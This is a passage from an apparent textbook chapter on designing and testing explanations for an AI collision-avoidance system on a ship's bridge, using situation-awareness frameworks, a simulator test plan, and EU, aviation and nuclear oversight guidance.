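The navigator would benefit from a button for reporting the fishing boat, shading over areas where the radar is weak, and a line showing the planned turn, but a screen that shows everything useful soon becomes too crowded to read. To choose what to include, a designer has to know which decisions the navigator makes and what information each one requires.

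### From interviews to a list of needs

A designer can work out what an operator needs to know by using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, which Sanneman and Shah (2022) summarise in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*. The designer identifies the operator's main goals, divides them into sub-goals and lists the decisions each sub-goal involves. For each decision, the designer writes down what the operator has to perceive, understand and predict.

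Most of this comes from interviews with experienced operators, and other operators then correct the draft. It is better for the designer to ask a navigator how they decide whether to give way than to ask what the screen should show, because the answer will be about the sea rather than existing instruments. A navigator asked about the screen will probably describe the present one with a few improvements.

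The navigator's main goal is to bring the ship safely to port, and one sub-goal is to pass other vessels at a safe distance. One of the decisions this involves is whether to give way to the tanker or hold course:

| Level | What the navigator needs to know about the sea | What the navigator needs to know about the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where are the tanker and the other vessels, and how are they moving? How deep is the water to the right? | Which vessels is it tracking? Are its data valid? Will it turn by itself or wait for approval? |
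| 2 | Is there a risk of collision? Which ship has to give way? | Why does it recommend a right turn? |
| 3 | How close will the tanker pass if neither ship turns, and how close after a turn of 20 degrees? | When will it turn? What would change its recommendation? |

Interviews only reveal needs that operators know they have. The officers of the Royal Majesty are unlikely to have listed "whether the position still comes from satellites", because they expected obvious signs if the satellite position was lost. Designers should also read accident reports and ask the system's developers how it can fail and what it can't detect.

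### What two frameworks add

Endsley built this analysis into a longer process called situation awareness-oriented design. Its three stages are analysing the operator's needs, designing the display to meet them according to a set of principles, and measuring the operator's awareness with the result. One principle is to present level 2 information directly, so the screen should state that the tanker will pass too close rather than leave the navigator to work this out from its bearing and speed. Another is to group information by goal, so the depth of the water should appear with the turn it limits, even if the depth comes from a different instrument.

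In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley divides the awareness that a human-AI team needs into awareness of the task, the AI system and the teamwork. She describes the process as a systematic way to develop transparent displays for AI systems, and gives an example of applying it to automated driving in a Tesla.

An example shows that designers can follow the process, but it doesn't show that the process leads to better displays than another would. Testing this would take an expensive experiment in which several teams design a display for the same system, half of them using the process, and navigators try all the displays. The measurement stage has stronger support, because SAGAT has detected expected differences between displays in many studies.

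Sanneman and Shah's framework, SAFE-AI, applies the three levels of awareness to explanations. Level 1 explanations cover what the system did or is doing. Level 2 covers why it did so and what that means for its goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for a different outcome. Counterfactual explanations therefore belong at level 3, and most feature attributions at level 2.

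The SAT model described earlier also has three levels, but it starts from what the system could show, whereas SAFE-AI starts from what a particular person needs for a particular task. Sanneman and Shah illustrate this with an imaginary rover searching for water on another planet. An engineer monitors the rover's condition and a scientist monitors its experiments, so they need different information about the same plan. On a ship, the navigator needs to know how a turn affects the passing distance, and the engineer needs to know how it affects the engines.

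The framework also separates two limits on workload: how much a person can take in from a single explanation, and how many explanations they can handle in a given time. A navigator may be able to read a one-line reason easily, but a new one for each of 15 ships in a crowded strait would still be a burden.

To evaluate explanations, Sanneman and Shah propose a test like SAGAT with questions about the AI system's behaviour. For the rover, the experimenter would freeze the simulation and ask the engineer how much charge the battery has, how much power the trip to the next site requires, and whether enough will be left for the experiment there. A navigator could answer every question about the system correctly and still miss the fishing boat, so the test has to be combined with questions about the sea.

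The evidence for SAFE-AI is limited. Sanneman and Shah proposed the framework in their 2022 paper and left experiments with people to future work. The favourable experiments they cite mostly tested displays based on SAT. They also point out that researchers have usually studied situation awareness in fast-changing environments, so the framework may be less useful for slower decisions. A designer can use it as a checklist for finding missing information, but this doesn't replace testing the interface.

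### Assigning each need to a display or an explanation

Two considerations decide where most of the information should go: how soon the navigator needs it, and whether the navigator would think to ask for it. For the decision about the tanker, the designer might choose these elements:

| Need | Where the navigator finds the answer |
|---|---|
| Which vessels the system is tracking | Boxes around them on the chart, at all times |
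| Whether its data are valid and who is steering | A small permanent indicator, with an alarm if either changes |
| What it will do, when, and how close the tanker will pass | A line on the chart with the time of the turn and the distance |
| Why it recommends this turn | One sentence below the chart, and thin lines for holding course and for a wider turn, each with its passing distance |
| What would change its recommendation | A button |
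| What it can't detect | A briefing before the voyage |
| How it weighted every factor | The record, for later review |

The first three rows provide display transparency. The fourth row is the explanation, most of which the navigator can check against the chart. The navigator also needs the "vessel not on chart" button to report the fishing boat.

At this stage the design is a set of guesses, and paper sketches or a rough version on a laptop are enough to find the worst ones. The designer can show a few navigators the screen, ask them to point to the ship that the system plans to avoid, and watch where they look first. If half of them mistake the thin lines for other ships' tracks, the designer can fix the problem in an afternoon, before booking a simulator.

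### A test plan for the navigator's screen

The main test should compare two versions of the screen that give the same recommendations and differ only in the explanation. If the designer instead compared the new screen with a bridge that had no AI, any benefit would probably come mostly from the recommendations rather than the explanation.

Suppose the developers recruit 40 navigators who are qualified to take charge of a watch and had no part in the design. After training, each navigator uses both versions on separate days, and half start with each version. The developers prepare two sets of 12 encounters of similar difficulty and swap them between the versions, so that any remaining difference in difficulty doesn't favor either version. Half the encounters start with the ships 6 miles apart, which gives the navigator about 12 minutes, and half start at 3 miles, which gives about 6. The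 navigators also have to answer the radio and keep the log, because if they had nothing else to do, the test would not reveal the effect of time spent reading.

| Encounters in each set | Recommendation | What the explanation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Right | A true reason for the turn |
| 2 | Wrong: it saves fuel but passes the tanker at 0.4 miles | The wider turn would leave 1.2 miles |
| 2 | Wrong: it leads towards a fishing boat that the system has not detected | Nothing, because the boat is missing here too |

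The two kinds of wrong advice need separate scores because the explanation should help with the first kind but can only do harm with the second, by making the recommended turn more convincing or keeping the navigator's eyes on the screen.

In some encounters, the simulator freezes so that the navigator can answer SAGAT questions about the sea and the system. The freezes are unpredictable but come only after the navigator has accepted or rejected the turn, because asking which vessels the system is tracking could reveal that a boat is missing. The plan does not require navigators to make their own judgement before the advice appears, since deciding first could reduce overreliance. It therefore counts how often they accept incorrect turns and reject correct ones.

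The developers should set the pass criteria before the test, or they will be tempted to choose ones the screen has already met. The figures here are invented, and real ones should depend on how much harm each kind of error can do.

| Measure | The version with the explanation passes if |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Navigators answer at least 5 percentage points more of the safety-critical questions correctly, with no drop on those about the sea |
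| Fuel-saving turns accepted | There are significantly fewer |
| Turns towards the boat accepted | The rate rises by no more than 5 points |
| Right turns rejected | The rate rises by no more than 5 points |
| Time | In encounters that start at 3 miles, navigators make 95 per cent of decisions within three minutes |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | The average rises by no more than 5 points |

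The explanation has to meet all six criteria, because navigators can learn more about the system and still become less safe. For example, their awareness might rise by 10 points while they also accept more turns towards the boat.

Forty navigators provide 80 cases of each kind of wrong advice per version. If the cases are independent and the explanation cuts acceptance of the fuel-saving turn from 40 to 20 per cent, the test has about a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The chance is only about one in four if the cut is from 40 to 30 per cent.

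It is harder to show that the criterion for the missing boat is met. With 80 cases per version and an acceptance rate near 40 per cent, the uncertainty in the difference between versions is about 15 points either way. Even if both versions had equal acceptance rates in the test, the explanation might still be increasing dangerous turns by as much as 15 points. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points would take about 740 cases per version, or 370 navigators. It is more realistic to report the uncertainty and rely on another safeguard against undetected boats, such as a lookout.

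The system is also wrong in a third of these encounters, which will make the navigators warier than they would be at sea. This affects both versions, so the comparison remains reasonably fair, but the developers should not use the results to predict how many errors crews will catch in service. To predict that, they would have to retest some of the navigators after they had used the system for months.

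### The EU AI Act

Whether a developer has to run such a test depends on the industry and the country. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, cover the information that operators of high-risk AI systems receive.

Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations, the arrangements for human oversight and any capability the system has to explain its output. The article does not require an explanation with every recommendation.

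Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 explicitly requires tests with users. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance, but it does not require operators to take part. A provider can meet much of Article 13 with a good manual. Compliance with Article 14 depends more on what people can actually do, so a simulator test would be strong evidence of it. A warning about overreliance might satisfy part of Article 14's wording, but it would offer little protection on a busy ship's bridge.

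These obligations do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days beforehand. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the fields the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The 2027 date covers safety components used in supplying electricity.

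Even then, Articles 13 and 14 would probably not apply directly to the collision-avoidance system. The Act lists marine equipment and civil aviation separately, and the EU has to take the requirements into account when it writes technical rules for these products. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes altogether.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most detailed guidance on explanations for operators. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA calls providing these explanations "operational explainability" and distinguishes them from the explanations that engineers and investigators need. How much explanation a system needs depends on its role. A system that only improves the detection of other aircraft needs no special explanations. A system that recommends a diversion needs them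 because the pilot has to judge the advice, and a system that acts under supervision needs them too.

For such systems, the applicant should decide which outputs need an explanation and make each explanation clear and valid. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation should let people check the answer. The applicant should also match the detail and timing of explanations to the situation, let users ask for more detail, and warn them of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. EASA sees no benefit in giving real-time explanations in time-critical situations.

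Some of the guidance fits poorly with the experimental results. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with little trust may want more detail. This may describe users' preferences, but those who trust a system too much most need information that could expose a mistake.

For systems that collaborate closely with people, EASA also asks for shared situation awareness. It calls the machine's part "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI. The shared awareness should reflect the user's, and the system should be able to change its situation representation when the user asks. A navigator could then add the fishing boat, though the system should keep such entries separate from its own data in case they are wrong.

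None of these objectives on explanations and shared awareness explicitly requires a user test. They mostly require the applicant to define, design or ensure something. But EASA expects users to perceive an explanation correctly and understand it in the context of their task, which is hard to demonstrate without watching them use it. For large aeroplanes, the flight-deck specification CS 25.1302 provides a stronger basis for user testing, because its guidance includes evaluations and tests with pilots among the ways to show compliance. EASA notes that the air traffic management rules contain no equivalent human-factors requirements for equipment design.

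The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. On its page for the proposal, EASA describes them as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. A second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA (2026) opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to systems with more autonomy, including some that operate with no person present.

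In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they have dealt with explanations, alerts, override and training, and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The paper does not specify what evidence applicants should provide, but a simulator test would be a far better way to check whether the role is realistic than a description of the display.

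### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks most clearly for evidence from users in its guidance. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) describes how NRC staff review the whole process of designing a control room, from the analysis of operators' tasks to the finished interface. The review includes a stage called integrated system validation, in which crews of plant operators work through normal operations and failures on a realistic simulator. The applicant measures plant and crew performance, situation awareness and workload, and compares the results with acceptance criteria set beforehand. Members of the design team may not serve as test participants.

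A companion document, NUREG-0700, contains guidelines for the interface itself, including displays for automated systems. Reviewers can check a screen against many of these guidelines without testing operators. Meeting them therefore shows that the screen contains suitable information in a suitable form, but does not show that crews use it well.

Both documents are guidance, not law, so an applicant can propose and justify another method. Both predate today's AI systems and were not written for software that learns. They may soon change, because a presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance within 18 months.

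Integrated validation tests the complete control room, usually without a second version for comparison. If a crew handles every failure well, the explanations may have helped, made no difference or slowed the crew slightly. To show that an explanation improves safety, an applicant would have to run the same scenarios without it.
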